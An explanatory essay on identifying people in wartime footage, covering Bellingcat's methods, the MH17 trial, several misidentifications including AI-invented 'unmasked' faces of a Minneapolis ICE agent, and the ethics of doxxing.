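Bellingcat and Global Legal Action Network chose to express confidence in words rather than grades, which can leave the strength of a face match unclear. "Strongly indicates" could describe a match that is 70 per cent likely to be right or one that is 98 per cent likely. A percentage would be worse in most cases, because users of public search sites would have to invent the figure. Publishing the evidence behind the phrase is a better remedy. The investigators also avoid vague language when they can deduce something with certainty.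 For example, a video posted on 12 March must show events on or before that date.

The Berkeley Protocol is stricter about identifying people than about identifying places. It warns that untrained people's analysis of human features can be inaccurate or prejudicial, and that facial recognition and gait analysis require a forensic expert. Trained examiners also vary widely in skill, so hiring one does not guarantee a correct answer. But an expert can explain the method in court and answer questions about it, which a volunteer with a FindClone score usually can't.

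These procedures are slow and expensive and, according to the methodology's foreword, may not suit organisations that need to process a lot of material quickly. Bellingcat also does faster monitoring so that it can publish promptly. Most names that circulate in a war come from work with far fewer checks.

### A Chechen commander in about an hour

A French company took about an hour to find a probable name, Hussein Mezhidov, for the soldier in Ramzan Kadyrov's video. On 1 March 2022 it began a 15-post Twitter thread about its search. The Washington Examiner (2022) reports that the company shared possible VKontakte profiles but no addresses, and that it later named a second soldier.

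The match had some support from the start, even without Mezhidov's profile, because Kadyrov had posted the clip himself and Mezhidov was a commander close to him. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a search for a bearded Chechen man will tend to return other bearded Chechen men, some of whom will also be fighters.

Later evidence about Mezhidov is much better. Threatologist's *Who is Khuseyn Mezhidov, one of the Chechen commanders implicated at Bucha?*, a specialist newsletter that transliterates his name differently, collects it from several places:

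- On 26 February 2022 Kadyrov claimed on Instagram that Chechen forces had captured a Ukrainian National Guard base, and added a clip of Mezhidov putting up a flag at a checkpoint.
- Other social media posts from the time placed Chechen forces in Hostomel, 30 kilometres from Kyiv.
- Reuters geolocated posts that put Mezhidov there.
- In July 2022 two posts on Mezhidov's own Telegram account recalled his time in Hostomel fondly.

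His own posts are the most useful evidence because a mistaken face match could not have made him write about Hostomel, though he may have exaggerated his part. Together, the evidence shows he was in Ukraine in the first days of the invasion, which makes the company's answer far more plausible. It does not quite prove that he is the man in front of the tanks, because another commander from the same force could have stood there. A repost of that clip on his account, or a comrade naming him in it, would come closer to proof.

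Reuters also reported that Mezhidov was possibly involved in the killing of civilians in Bucha, the town next to Hostomel, but this remains unproven. Threatologist acknowledges that it has not established exactly where he operated or when he left Ukraine. The newsletter is less careful about a post of 25 July 2022 in which Mezhidov declared that he carries out the orders of Kadyrov, the head of Chechnya. It calls the post firm evidence of command responsibility, the legal doctrine that allows courts to hold commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates. But the post concerns Kadyrov's authority over Mezhidov. A prosecutor using the doctrine against Mezhidov would have to show what Mezhidov's own men did, what he knew about it and what he failed to do.

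### Four names in the MH17 case

On 17 July 2014 a missile from a Russian-made Buk anti-aircraft system brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The search for those responsible relied heavily on voice recordings. Ukraine's security service published intercepted phone calls in which the speakers used call signs, so investigators had to work out who they were.

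Bellingcat's *A Birdie is Flying Towards You* (2019) shows how this can work without any face match. In one call a man with the call sign "Naemnik", meaning mercenary, warns the separatist leader Igor Bezler that a "birdie", slang for an aircraft, is flying towards him. Bellingcat identified the caller in four steps:

1. In a second call, Bezler says that the plane came down beyond the town of Yenakieve. This suggested that he was in his stronghold, Horlivka.
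2. The airliner was flying at 914 kilometres an hour on a known path. If it was heading towards Horlivka, the person who spotted it was probably to the north-west, near the town of Dzerzhynsk.
3. A search for fighters from that area who used the call sign led to the town's militia commandant, who called himself "Naemnik" on two social media profiles.
4. In a video from 2015 the commandant had the same deep, asthmatic voice as the man in the call.

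The result is stronger because Bellingcat worked out the area before it had a candidate, so the commandant's post in Dzerzhynsk was a test of the theory. The weak point is the time. The security service dated the call to two minutes before the missile hit, when the plane had already passed Horlivka and could no longer have been flying towards it. Bellingcat suggests that the caller misjudged the plane's position or that the time stamp was off by a minute or two, in which the airliner would have flown 15 to 30 kilometres. The investigators also relied on their own hearing to compare the voices. The commandant was not among the men who later stood trial.

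Bellingcat checked the intercepts against other evidence because they came from one side in the war. The route discussed in the calls matched the route of the missile launcher in photos and videos. Three separatist leaders admitted that some of the voices were theirs, and analysts at two research institutions confirmed the voices of two Russian officers. The security service could still have misdated a call or released it without its context, as Bezler complained.

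Several hours after Bellingcat published the report on 19 June 2019, the Joint Investigation Team, the Dutch-led criminal inquiry, announced arrest warrants for four commanders from the self-declared separatist Donetsk People's Republic: Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy, Leonid Kharchenko and Oleg Pulatov (Bellingcat, *JIT Indictments and Reactions*, 2019). Bellingcat's report has a chapter on confirming Pulatov's identity. Its agreement with the official inquiry is reassuring, but the two are not separate confirmations because both relied on intercepts from the same Ukrainian agency.

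The trial court had more sources to compare. In November 2022 its judges read out a summary of their reasons, recorded in the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022). They found that investigators had convincingly identified the people on the calls. Phone-mast data showed the speakers' phones moving along the route where bystanders had filmed the launcher. Two sets of photographs of a smoke trail, taken from different towns, pointed to an area just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi, and satellite images showed changes in a field there. A crew member's body contained a bow-tie-shaped fragment from a Buk warhead. The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so many kinds of evidence so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace.

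The judges were also wary of sources that repeat each other. A witness known as M58 said that he had fought for the separatists and seen the missile launch. He could have learned the public facts from the news, so it mattered that investigators had also checked his account of his service against unpublished information. The defence put forward reports by an American agency, but the judges gave them little weight because the agency had restated the conclusions of Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, without doing its own investigation.

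All of this established who the four men were and what had hit the plane, but not what each man had done, which the verdicts depended on.

| Accused | What the court found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dubinskiy | Initiated the launcher's arrival and directed its transport | Life imprisonment |
| Kharchenko | Escorted the launcher and organised its guard at the launch site | Life imprisonment |
| Girkin | As the highest military commander, could decide whether to use it; no proof that he knew of it beforehand | Life imprisonment |
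| Pulatov | Knew of the launcher, met the convoy and saw it; no proof that he contributed to its use | Acquittal |

Pulatov comes closest to what a viewer of wartime footage would call "involved". He commanded troops in the area, his superior told him that the launcher was coming, and he met Kharchenko outside a shop in Snizhne while the launcher was there. Shortly afterwards he tried to phone a number belonging to the launcher's crew, but the call did not connect. The judges could not establish what he and Kharchenko had said to each other. Kharchenko already had his orders from Dubinskiy and carried on without Pulatov, who was not near the field when the missile was fired.

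The court convicted Girkin although it could not prove that he had known about the launcher beforehand. Under Dutch law, a person can be guilty of a crime that others carried out if he accepted that it would happen and had the power to decide whether it did. Girkin met both conditions because of his rank, his requests to Moscow for anti-aircraft weapons and his conduct afterwards, when he helped to get the launcher back to Russia. Pulatov had seen the launcher but met only the first condition, so the court acquitted him. A photograph of the meeting in Snizhne, with every face correctly named, would have pointed an observer to Pulatov rather than Girkin.

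According to the District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court* (2022), it remains unclear why the crew aimed at MH17, and the case file did not show who gave the order to fire. In Cameroon, the court acquitted two men who were visible at the killings. Neither case supports treating everyone whom investigators name in a video as guilty of what it shows.

### Testing a story by who is in it

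Most wartime identifications are used to test whether a story about a picture can be true, rather than as evidence in a murder trial. A name helps only when combined with other facts about the person, and any of those facts can be wrong.

The Russian cruiser Moskva sank in the Black Sea on 14 April 2022, and Russia's defence ministry announced that the crew had been evacuated. Two days later it released a short video that it said showed the head of the navy meeting members of the crew in Sevastopol. Suppose an investigator matches one of the sailors to a photograph on his family's social media pages. The investigator can conclude that he survived only if the match is right, he was on board when the ship was hit, and the video was filmed after the sinking.

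The date is the weakest of these. The same men could have stood in the same square in March, and even a perfect face match would not reveal that. The investigator would have to date the video from shadows, weather or something in the picture that did not exist before 14 April. A living crew member might also have been on leave that week, so identifying him would not prove that he was a survivor.

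Even if all three hold, each identification covers only one man, so identification is better at refuting a sweeping claim than at confirming it. About 100 sailors appear in the video, and the ministry later said that 396 had been rescued, one had died and 27 were missing. Naming all 100 would not show the other families what had happened to their relatives. But a single sailor who was on board and never came home would disprove a claim that everybody had been saved.

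In other cases the person turns out to be someone else. The clearest example is the weeping Ukrainian "conscript" whose face DW traced to a Russian streamer. People were still sharing clips of this kind almost a year after DW's check, when Full Fact published *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026) at the end of September. The argument against the clip DW checked is that the face belongs to the streamer and that the streamer was not a Ukrainian conscript on his way to the front. The second claim is easy to check because he broadcasts to a large audience. The first depends on a face search, and a real conscript might look like him.

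The other clip from the same TikTok account helps here because it used the face of another well-known Russian, Aleksei Gubanov. One resemblance between a conscript and an internet personality could be chance, but two from one account are much harder to explain that way. Still, a face match can't show how the face got into the video. The match would look the same if the streamer had put on a uniform and acted the scene, so the conclusion that the clip is AI-made needs separate evidence, such as the faulty helmet and the detector's result. The method also fails if the software invents a face that belongs to nobody. The search may then return no one, or only lookalikes, and neither result would show that the conscript is real.

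In August 2026 a victim was misidentified. Russian military channels celebrated the "elimination" of enemy forces in eastern Ukraine. According to *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds to look his target in the eye* (Bellini, 2026), independent monitors then realised that the footage showed an explosive drone, steered by a pilot through its camera, targeting a young civilian. Refuting the channels' story requires establishing who the person was, that they were not in the armed forces, and that they were not taking part in the fighting at that moment.

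The last two are harder to establish than a name. A profile that shows a student or a shop assistant may be years old, and in a country under invasion people join the army quickly. Families, employers and local officials can say what the person was doing that week, although the other side will call them biased. Civilians can also take part in fighting, as some have in Ukraine. Bellingcat and Global Legal Action Network therefore ask investigators not to overuse the word "civilian", which is a legal term as well as an everyday one, and to describe what is visible, such as a young man in jeans and a T-shirt. That caution suits an evidence file, but a fact-checker answering a channel's boast about a dead "fighter" also has to explain why the evidence points to a civilian. This evidence does not establish what the drone pilot believed, which depends on what the camera showed him.

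Finally, a real person may be called an actor. The Russian embassy claimed that Marianna Vyshemirsky had played several pregnant women in Mariupol. Anyone could test this claim, which was false if she and the woman rescuers carried out on a stretcher were different people. Associated Press journalists had photographed both. Two days after the attack, they found Vyshemirsky in another hospital with her newborn daughter. The woman on the stretcher and her baby died.

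A face comparison could have separated the two women, but the birth and the deaths are better evidence because they don't depend on how alike two people look. They are also evidence that the pregnancy wasn't staged. The embassy's supporters relied instead on one woman's beauty blog, but a patient could run a beauty blog as easily as an actress could, so the blog made neither story more likely. It persuaded people because it was easy to confirm, and confirming it let them feel they had checked the story.

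Her identity refutes the claim that she was acting, but it can't establish who attacked the hospital or whether soldiers were using it, as Russian officials also alleged. Answering those questions requires evidence about the building, the weapon and the forces nearby, and a patient who was indoors during the explosion may know very little about any of them.

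## How investigators and crowds name the wrong person

The Russian embassy had a motive for misdescribing Marianna Vyshemirsky, but people with no such motive also put the wrong name to a face. Their errors tend to start when they accept a lookalike without other evidence, confuse people who share a name, repeat an official mistake, take repetition for confirmation, or trust a face that software has made up.

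### The prisoner who said "Slava Ukraini"

On 6 March 2023 Ukrainian bloggers shared a video of an unarmed prisoner in Ukrainian uniform. He smokes a cigarette and says "Slava Ukraini" ("Glory to Ukraine"), and people off screen shoot him dead. The next day, Farrell (2023) noted in *Search ongoing for identity of Ukrainian POW allegedly executed by Russia* that the original source, place and date were unknown and the man's face was blurry.

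Ukraine's 30th Mechanised Brigade said on 7 March that the unarmed soldier whose execution was filmed was probably one of its own, Tymofii Shadura, who had gone missing near Bakhmut on 3 February. The army's General Staff soon said the same, adding that an investigation would have to confirm it. Shadura's sister told a journalist that she was "90% sure", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kyiv provisionally ID'd unarmed soldier whose execution was recorded and published online* (2023). The General Staff's statement seems to have repeated the brigade's, though a reader could easily have counted them as two sources.

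The same day, the journalist Yurii Butusov named a different man, Oleksandr Matsiievskyi of the 163rd Territorial Defence Battalion. Matsiievskyi had disappeared near Bakhmut on 30 December, and his family had buried him in February. Butusov wrote that Matsiievskyi's mother and comrades had recognised him. He also said that the bullet wounds recorded in the autopsy closely matched the shots in the video, and that comrades remembered Matsiievskyi having a plaster above his right eye, as the prisoner does.

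Recognition by relatives could not identify the man in the video, because each candidate had a relative who recognised him. Even family can misidentify someone in a blurry clip, and both women had reason to fear that they were watching their own relative die. The autopsy was better evidence, because the burial took place before the video appeared and the doctor could not have tailored the description of the wounds to match it. The plaster is weaker evidence, since the comrades described it after the video was public and may have partly remembered it from there. Nobody could compare Shadura's body with the video in the same way. His brigade said that, if he was the man in the video, his body was still in occupied territory.

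On 12 March Ukraine's security service, the SBU, confirmed that the prisoner was Matsiievskyi. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine's Security Service confirms identity of soldier killed by Russians*, the SBU relied on conversations with relatives and comrades, analysis of photos and videos, and a forensic comparison of his portrait with the video. The SBU dated the killing to 30 December, the day he went missing, according to Fakty's *SSU confirms the identity of a serviceman shot by Russians* (2023). Zelensky made him a Hero of Ukraine on 12 March.

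Matsiievskyi's mother, Paraska Demchuk, had buried him in his home town of Nizhyn. Kyiv Post reports that the family did not know how he died until the video came out. By then it was being watched across the country, and the army was saying that the man in it was Shadura. For five days, Shadura's family had an official statement that he had probably died a hero's death. They learned from the correction only that he was not the man in the video, and he was still missing, as he had been since 3 February.

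The name spread even though the brigade and the General Staff had both hedged. Farrell's article shows another way to report such a dispute. It sets out both versions and the evidence for them without printing either man's name.

### Lookalikes

In November 2022, videos from Makiivka, a village in eastern Ukraine, showed Russian soldiers lying face down in a farmyard and later dead. The Moscow Times' *Visual Investigation Details Captive Russian Troops’ Deaths By Shooting* (2022) reports that The New York Times verified the footage and that experts disagreed over whether the Ukrainian soldiers had committed a war crime or acted in self-defence. An anonymous pro-Russian account then claimed that a bearded Ukrainian soldier in the video was Chris Naganuma, an American photojournalist and army veteran. Naganuma began to receive death threats.

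SOFREP's *American Photojournalist* gives Naganuma's side and relies mostly on his own account. SOFREP is a US military news site that openly supports Ukraine. Naganuma says he flew to Europe on 10 November and entered Ukraine on the 12th, the day the first video of the killings appeared on Telegram. A border stamp could confirm his date of entry. The accuser's only evidence was that both men had beards and looked slightly alike. When Naganuma protested, he says, "They just called me a liar".

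Sometimes people match a face to a group rather than to an individual. In October 2024, as officials reported that North Korea was sending troops to fight for Russia, a post on X labeled a captive in a photograph a North Korean deserter. Annie Lab's *Misleading* (2024) found that he was a Russian sniper from a region bordering Mongolia, whom Ukrainian troops had reportedly arrested in 2022.

An expert can also mistake a lookalike for the person in a photograph. On 23 August 2019 a man travelling as "Vadim Sokolov" murdered Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, a former Chechen commander, in a Berlin park, and police arrested him. An anonymous tip said the killer was Vladimir Stepanov, a former police officer from St Petersburg serving 24 years for murder. The New York Times reported the tip without endorsing it. According to Meduza's *A coalition of investigative journalists says ‘The New York Times’ is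 wrong* (2019), a facial recognition expert compared the arrest photograph with possible pictures of Stepanov from his trial and told the newspaper with "90-percent certainty" that they showed the same man.

That figure was worth less than it sounded. The tipster had apparently picked Stepanov because he looked like the killer, so a face comparison mostly repeated the test that had produced his name. Bellingcat and its partners had received what seems to have been the same tip weeks earlier, and they too noticed the resemblance, the similar age and the matching initials. Bellingcat's *New Evidence Links Russian State to Berlin Assassination* (2019) explains why they rejected it:

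- They obtained two passport photographs of Stepanov, and Hassan Ugail, a professor at Bradford who specialises in face recognition, concluded that he and "Sokolov" were different people.
- Two former police officers who had been in prison with Stepanov recognised him in the passport photographs but not in the killer's.
- One of them said that Stepanov had no tattoos. The killer had tattoos on both arms.
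- A prison officer photographed Stepanov in the yard in mid-September, and Bellingcat matched the yard to public footage of the prison.

The last item would be decisive on its own if the photograph is genuine, because the killer was by then in German custody. Bellingcat assumes the expert made a mistake because the trial picture showed only part of a face, turned away from the camera. That fits what is known about identifying people from poor pictures, but nobody tested it.

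The killer was Vadim Krasikov. Bellingcat's *Berlin Assassination* (2021) reports a face comparison with Microsoft's software and, more usefully, a beach photograph of Krasikov in a tank top. The tattoo on his left shoulder matches one in the police photograph of "Sokolov" in both pattern and position.

### A masked agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 an agent of the US immigration service ICE shot dead Renee Good, aged 37, in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. Within hours, users of X asked Grok to "unmask" him, and several versions of a picture of a bare-faced man spread across social media. Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, traced them to screenshots of the masked agent that people had edited with Grok.

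No software can recover a face in this way, because the camera never recorded the missing part. A digital picture is a grid of brightness measurements. Blurring or shrinking it replaces groups of measurements with their average, and the original measurements cannot be worked out from that average. If four neighbouring pixels average 100, they may have been 100, 100, 100 and 100, or 40, 160, 60 and 140. Enlarging a face from 14 by 14 pixels to 224 by 224 requires 256 pixels for each one in the original. The software chooses values that look plausible, given the faces it was trained on. The result is a sharp face that fits the blur, but many other faces would fit it equally well.

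AI enhancement is less reliable on a masked face than on a blurred one. The visible pixels show something of the eyes and the width of the head but almost nothing of the mouth or chin, so the software supplies typical ones. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* quotes an expert who says that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details". A face search on the enhanced image then finds people who resemble the invented face. Combining many frames of the same video is sounder, since each frame adds real measurements, but it can't show what is under a mask that stays on.

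People soon attached the name Steve Grove to the Minneapolis picture. NPR could not establish where the name came from. By the next morning people were attacking at least two men called Steve Grove, neither linked to the shooting. One owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and woke to find his Facebook page full of abuse. The other is chief executive of the Minnesota Star Tribune newspaper, and Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* suggests the rumour may have started with him. The Star Tribune blamed a "coordinated online disinformation campaign", but the evidence fits an ordinary rumour just as well.

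PolitiFact noticed that the gun-shop owner does resemble the man in the AI pictures. Anyone who looked him up could easily have taken this as confirmation, but the pictures did not show the agent. The owner was not in Minnesota, did not work for ICE and, by his own account, had 20 inches of hair. A better lead came from a federal court filing that named the officer. It matched Vice-President JD Vance's public statement that a car had dragged the same agent in June.

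The victim was misidentified too. Briceño (2026) explains in *This isn’t a photo of Renee Nicole Good* that a photograph shared as one of Good showed another woman. The English department at Good's former university had posted it on Facebook in 2020.

### Crowds

Thousands of people repeated the name Steve Grove or saw others repeat it, but if they were all copying one guess, the thousandth post added no evidence to the first. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right still has a 10 per cent chance after 10,000 people have shared it. The best-known example of a crowd naming the wrong person is from April 2013, when Reddit and Twitter users named Sunil Tripathi, a missing student, as a suspect in the Boston Marathon bombing. He had nothing to do with the attack, and his body was found days later.

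Crowds can also split between guesses, as they did in July 2022 over the "sadistic cowboy", a man filmed torturing a Ukrainian prisoner. The Moscow Times' *Graphic Footage Appears to Show Russian Fighter Castrating Ukrainian Prisoner of War* (2022) reports that some observers placed him in the Chechen "Akhmat" forces, while others said he came from Kalmykia, another Russian region. The Insider, which called the media's early attempts to name him "misguided", concluded that he was from Tuva and had served with Akhmat. The first group was therefore right about the unit, but viewers in July had no good way to tell which group to believe.

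### Names after Bucha

On 4 April 2022, days after Russian troops withdrew from Bucha, Ukraine's military intelligence published a list of soldiers of Russia's 64th Motorised Rifle Brigade. Ukrainska Pravda's *Main Intelligence Directorate of Ukraine published a list of Russian soldiers* (2022) described them as having committed crimes in the town. The list ran to 87 pages and gave dates of birth and passport data, according to Kholodnova's *Ukrainian intelligence has released a list of Russian military from 64 Brigade*. Such details help distinguish two men with the same name. They show that a man belonged to the brigade, but not that he killed anyone or was even in Bucha.

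Prosecutors were more selective, naming ten soldiers of the brigade later that month after combining radio intercepts, satellite images, security camera footage, witness statements and social media posts, according to The Press Democrat's *Ukraine singles out Russian soldiers for atrocities in Bucha*. They then published the name and photograph of a man they described as a commander in Russia's National Guard, and accused him of killing four unarmed people. Witnesses to the killings had picked him out of a video from a courier's office in Mazyr, Belarus.

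He told reporters that he did not serve in the National Guard and that anyone could send a parcel from there (NV, *Ukraine's prosecutors name first suspect in Bucha massacre*, 2022). A guilty man would probably deny it too, so his denial doesn't prove that he was misidentified. But the method has a weakness. A police line-up normally includes people known to be innocent, so a mistaken witness has a good chance of picking one and exposing the mistake. If the witnesses saw only men in the courier's office, anyone they picked would have looked like a suspect.

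The 64th Brigade's list also drew attention away from some of the killers. In December 2022 The New York Times named 22 Russian servicemen who had used murdered residents' phones to call home, often within hours of the killings. It traced them to a different unit, the 234th Regiment, and two paratroopers confirmed that they had served in it and been in Bucha (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NYT reveals names of 22 Russian servicemen* (2022)). Both units may have committed crimes in the town, but the 64th Brigade's list was the wrong place to look for the men who made those calls.

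### Bellingcat's disputed names

Bellingcat handled the Berlin tip well, but at least one of its other identifications is still disputed. In December 2017 it and The Insider announced that "Delfin", a call sign the MH17 investigators were trying to trace, belonged to a Russian general, Nikolai Tkachev. Bellingcat's *Russian Colonel General Identified as Key MH17 Figure* (2017) claims "a high degree of certainty". The evidence was mainly his voice. Reporters recorded phone calls with Tkachev on the pretext of interviewing him for another story, and two institutes, one American and one Lithuanian, compared the recordings with the intercepted calls. Each found it "highly probable" that the same man was speaking, according to VOA.

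Tkachev denied having been in Ukraine in 2014. The Joint Investigation Team said it would examine the finding. Tkachev was not among the four men it accused in 2019, but investigators can have many reasons for not charging someone. Roman Dobrokhotov of The Insider argued that the voice analysis, combined with the other facts, made the identification nearly certain. That depends on which facts he means. For example, the speakers on the intercepts call Delfin by Tkachev's first name and patronymic, but if the reporters used those names to find Tkachev, the names can't also count as evidence that he is Delfin.

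Another of its identifications passed an outside check. In 2018 Bellingcat and The Insider named one of the suspects in the Skripal poisoning as Alexander Mishkin, relying partly on leaked databases and anonymous sources that readers could not check. The Associated Press then sent a reporter to Mishkin's home town, where several residents recognised the suspect as the man they knew, according to Salon (2018).

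Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* promises a note at the bottom of any article that contained incorrect information, and it treats even a misspelt name as a possible factual error. These notes help readers who return to the article, but they do not provide a count of the people Bellingcat has wrongly named.

### Why there is no error rate

Nobody knows the overall error rate for identifying people in wartime photos and videos, because nobody records how many people are named or how many are named wrongly. Newsrooms, prosecutors, intelligence agencies and anonymous accounts all publish names, and many posts later disappear.

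The errors that come to light are also a biased sample. The gun-shop owner in Missouri was alive, free to talk to reporters and easy to believe. A dead soldier can't object, and a living one who objects may be lying. If 100 of 1,000 published names are wrong but only 20 of the mistakes surface, counting corrections gives an error rate of 2 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent.

Official figures give little indication of how often the wrong person is named. By February 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors had served notices of suspicion on 211 Russian soldiers over Bucha and the surrounding district (Romanenko, *Ukraine's prosecutor general*, 2026), but a notice is only an accusation. Even whether a suspect is alive can be in dispute. Ukraine's security service named one commander as a suspect in 2023, although the Ukrainian military had reported his death in May 2022 (Meduza, *Ukraine names Hero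 of Russia as commander responsible*, 2023). The false match rates of software do not measure the overall error rate either, because they leave out how people choose the picture, judge the candidates and decide what to publish.

Testers could measure at least part of the problem by giving investigators footage of volunteers and counting the wrong names. Bellingcat has done something similar with AI models, testing them on photographs whose locations it already knew. The identification test would probably understate the error rate in real cases, because volunteers would have no enemies to accuse them falsely and nobody would be racing to publish first.

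### Checks that catch each kind of error

Without an error rate, the evidence for any safeguard comes from individual cases.

| Cause | Check | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike | Test something other than the face, such as a tattoo or where the person was that day | Ruled out Stepanov and later supported Krasikov |
| Shared name | Require a second detail, such as an employer, a home town or a date of birth | Would have cleared the gun-shop owner, but the crowd did not wait |
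| Official mistake | Ask what the agency's evidence is and look for a rival account | Butusov produced autopsy evidence against the army's version on the same day |
| Repetition | Find the first post and ask how its author knew | NPR found no clear origin for "Steve Grove" |
| Invented face | Find the original footage and never search with an AI-altered face | Duke traced the unmasked pictures to Grok |

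Contacting the person can help with all five. After Ukrainian prosecutors named a soldier from security-camera footage of the killing of two civilians, Radio Liberty reached him. He admitted he was visible in parts of the video but said somebody had added the shooting (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukraine identifies Russian soldier accused of shooting two civilians* (2022)). The Insider also spoke to the man it had identified as the torturer in the cowboy hat. He confirmed that he was in Russian television footage from a chemical plant but called the torture video a fabrication.

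Admissions like these are strong evidence of an accused man's identity, because he gains nothing by placing himself in the picture, but they don't settle what he did. The link between the plant and the torture still rests on the matching face, hat and bracelet, and on a white car with a "Z" on its door that also appears in another video of the same group, although The Insider wrote that the call removed every last doubt. The matches are good evidence, and the man's claim never to have seen the car makes his account less credible.

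Investigators can also publish less than they suspect. Bellingcat's *The Man in the Matching Uniform* (2024) examines a photograph from Syria of a man holding a severed head, his face obscured. Bellingcat matched his uniform to that of a known Russian fighter but said only that they were "possibly" the same man. In an earlier investigation, it identified drivers from the Russian brigade that had moved Buk missiles towards Ukraine, removed their names from the public report and gave the names to investigators, according to The Moscow Times' *Bellingcat Reveals Russian Soldiers Who Transported MH17 Buk Missiles*. A wrong name could still waste investigators' time, but withholding it from the public would keep strangers from using the report to find the man online.

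## When naming someone becomes doxxing

Bellingcat withheld the names of the missile brigade's drivers from the public, although it was confident enough to give them to investigators. Publishing even a correct name can do harm, so anyone who has established one still has to decide whether the public needs it. The named person may be hunted by an enemy army, have their family threatened by strangers, and be linked to the footage in search results for years.

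### What counts as doxxing

The word "doxxing", for publishing someone's identity or details without consent in a way that exposes them to harm, goes back to hackers of the 1990s, who took revenge on rivals by "dropping documents" about them. The philosopher David Douglas separates three forms of it in an article that much of the later literature builds on (Douglas (2016), in *Doxing*):

- Deanonymising doxxing reveals who an anonymous person is.
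- Targeting doxxing reveals where to find someone, for example by giving a home address.
- Delegitimising doxxing reveals intimate information that damages someone's credibility.

Definitions of doxxing differ on whether it requires an intent to harm. In *Doxing*, Molas (2024) reviews 17 academic papers and quotes a 2014 definition that requires an intention to cause embarrassment, humiliation and damage. That would exclude a fact-checker who names a conscript to correct a caption without considering the effect on his family. A definition based on harm would include the fact-checker, but also a newspaper that names a general wanted for a massacre. Calling something doxxing therefore doesn't settle whether it was wrong. Douglas accepts that some doxxing is justified, but he puts the burden of proof on the publisher.

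Publishing someone's information can be doxxing even if it was already public. From 1997 an American website, the Nuremberg Files, listed doctors who performed abortions, along with details about their families. Anyone could already look up a clinic's address, but Douglas counts the site as targeting doxxing because it presented the information in a way that encouraged harassment. Similarly, a soldier's VKontakte page may be open to everyone but have had only 50 visitors before somebody links it to a video of a burning village.

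### Seven people in the footage

The case for naming someone depends on what the name tells the public, who could misuse it, and whether a vaguer description would do.

| Person | What the name adds | Who could use it to do harm | Would less do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander filmed giving orders | Connects the order with a rank and with other incidents | Enemy forces, who may know him already | Rarely |
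| Conscript who posted a selfie | Usually nothing beyond his unit's presence | Strangers, enemy intelligence, his own superiors | Yes: unit, place and date |
| Prisoner | Little, except to his family | His captors, or his own state if he criticised it | Yes: a blurred face |
| Dead soldier | Evidence of a loss that his government hides | People who taunt or defraud his relatives | Often: a unit or a total |
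| Victim | Can show that she is real | People who call her an actress, occupying forces | Often, and she should decide |
| Bystander | Nothing | Police, if filming is illegal | Yes: crop or blur |
| Propagandist using a false name | Can expose a deception | People who want to silence him | Sometimes: his employer |

Naming the commander is the easiest to justify. Viewers could follow him from one clip to another by his nickname, "Abu Lulu", but his full name distinguishes him from anyone else who uses that nickname and lets a court or border official act on the evidence. His address and his relatives' names would not help with either.

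A conscript in a photo or video may have had no choice about being there. Blurring his face does little to protect him if the article quotes his caption or shows a distinctive background, because a reader can search for either and find the original post. It is safer to describe the post and let a second newsroom check the original. Readers then have to trust two newsrooms, which is a real drawback, though a small one if the only question is which brigade was in a village.

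A prisoner's consent means little because his captors control his food and release. The harm of naming a dead soldier falls on his relatives. The names of the dead can still be good evidence. In spring 2022, when Russia had not updated its official death toll since 25 March, independent media counted more than 3,000 deaths in local news and social media posts, over twice the official figure. Such a count needs no photographs of corpses, and many of the names come from notices the families published.

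Marianna Vyshemirsky's accusers made her name part of the story, so anonymity could no longer protect her. But if a victim's name has not come out, witnesses, hospital staff or a second news agency may be able to establish that she is genuine, and publishing her name could bring her the abuse that Vyshemirsky received from both sides. In *Not Just Words*, Flewelling (2023) treats the doxxing of civilians as one way war spreads beyond the battlefield.

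Propagandists are the hardest case. If a "resident of Donetsk" who describes Ukrainian atrocities is really an employee of a Moscow broadcaster, his identity refutes his claim to be a witness. Douglas sees at least an initial public interest in exposing people who use a false name to deceive others for personal gain. But readers may need to know only that the supposed resident works for the broadcaster, not his name. Exposure can also lead to a person losing his job, as happened to the Reddit moderator known as Violentacrez after the blog Gawker named him. Even *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech*, which defends unmasking hate speech, limits its defence to liberal democracies and does not allow a publisher to release every kind of identifying information. The limit to liberal democracies matters in wartime because the Russian government regards a citizen who criticises the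 invasion under a false name as a propagandist. A rule that allows the unmasking of any partisan with a pseudonym would expose him to prison.

### The argument for publishing a name

A fact-checker who wants to name a person in a video needs four premises:

1. The false claim matters.
2. Refuting it requires the name.
3. The evidence for the name is strong.
4. The likely harm is proportionate to the benefit.

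People in a war tend to think that every claim about it matters. GIJN's guide lists fact-checking social media hoaxes as an acceptable reason for reporters to use face search, and that could cover almost any viral clip. Douglas uses a narrower test from the philosopher Sissela Bok: the public has a legitimate interest in matters that might affect its welfare, but curiosity has to give way to privacy. Identifying the people in a fake surrender video easily passes this test, but identifying a man who swears at a checkpoint probably doesn't, even if millions have watched him.

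The second premise fails most often. Volunteers exposed the staged dashcam video without naming either actor, and Knack's fact-checkers needed only the fact that the supposed Russian general was a former border guard. The best reason to publish a name when a government disputes who somebody is is that readers can't check a claim about an anonymous man. The two men suspected of poisoning Sergei Skripal said on Russian television that they were tourists, and without their real names readers could not have checked the claim that they were military intelligence officers. But when a caption is false because the footage is old or from another country, the date or place refutes it, and readers can check that without a name.

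The third premise is harder to meet for a list than for one person. An identification that is 98 per cent likely to be right may be good enough for a single commander whom reporters can also contact. If a website lists 71,000 people on equally strong evidence, about 1,420 entries will be wrong.

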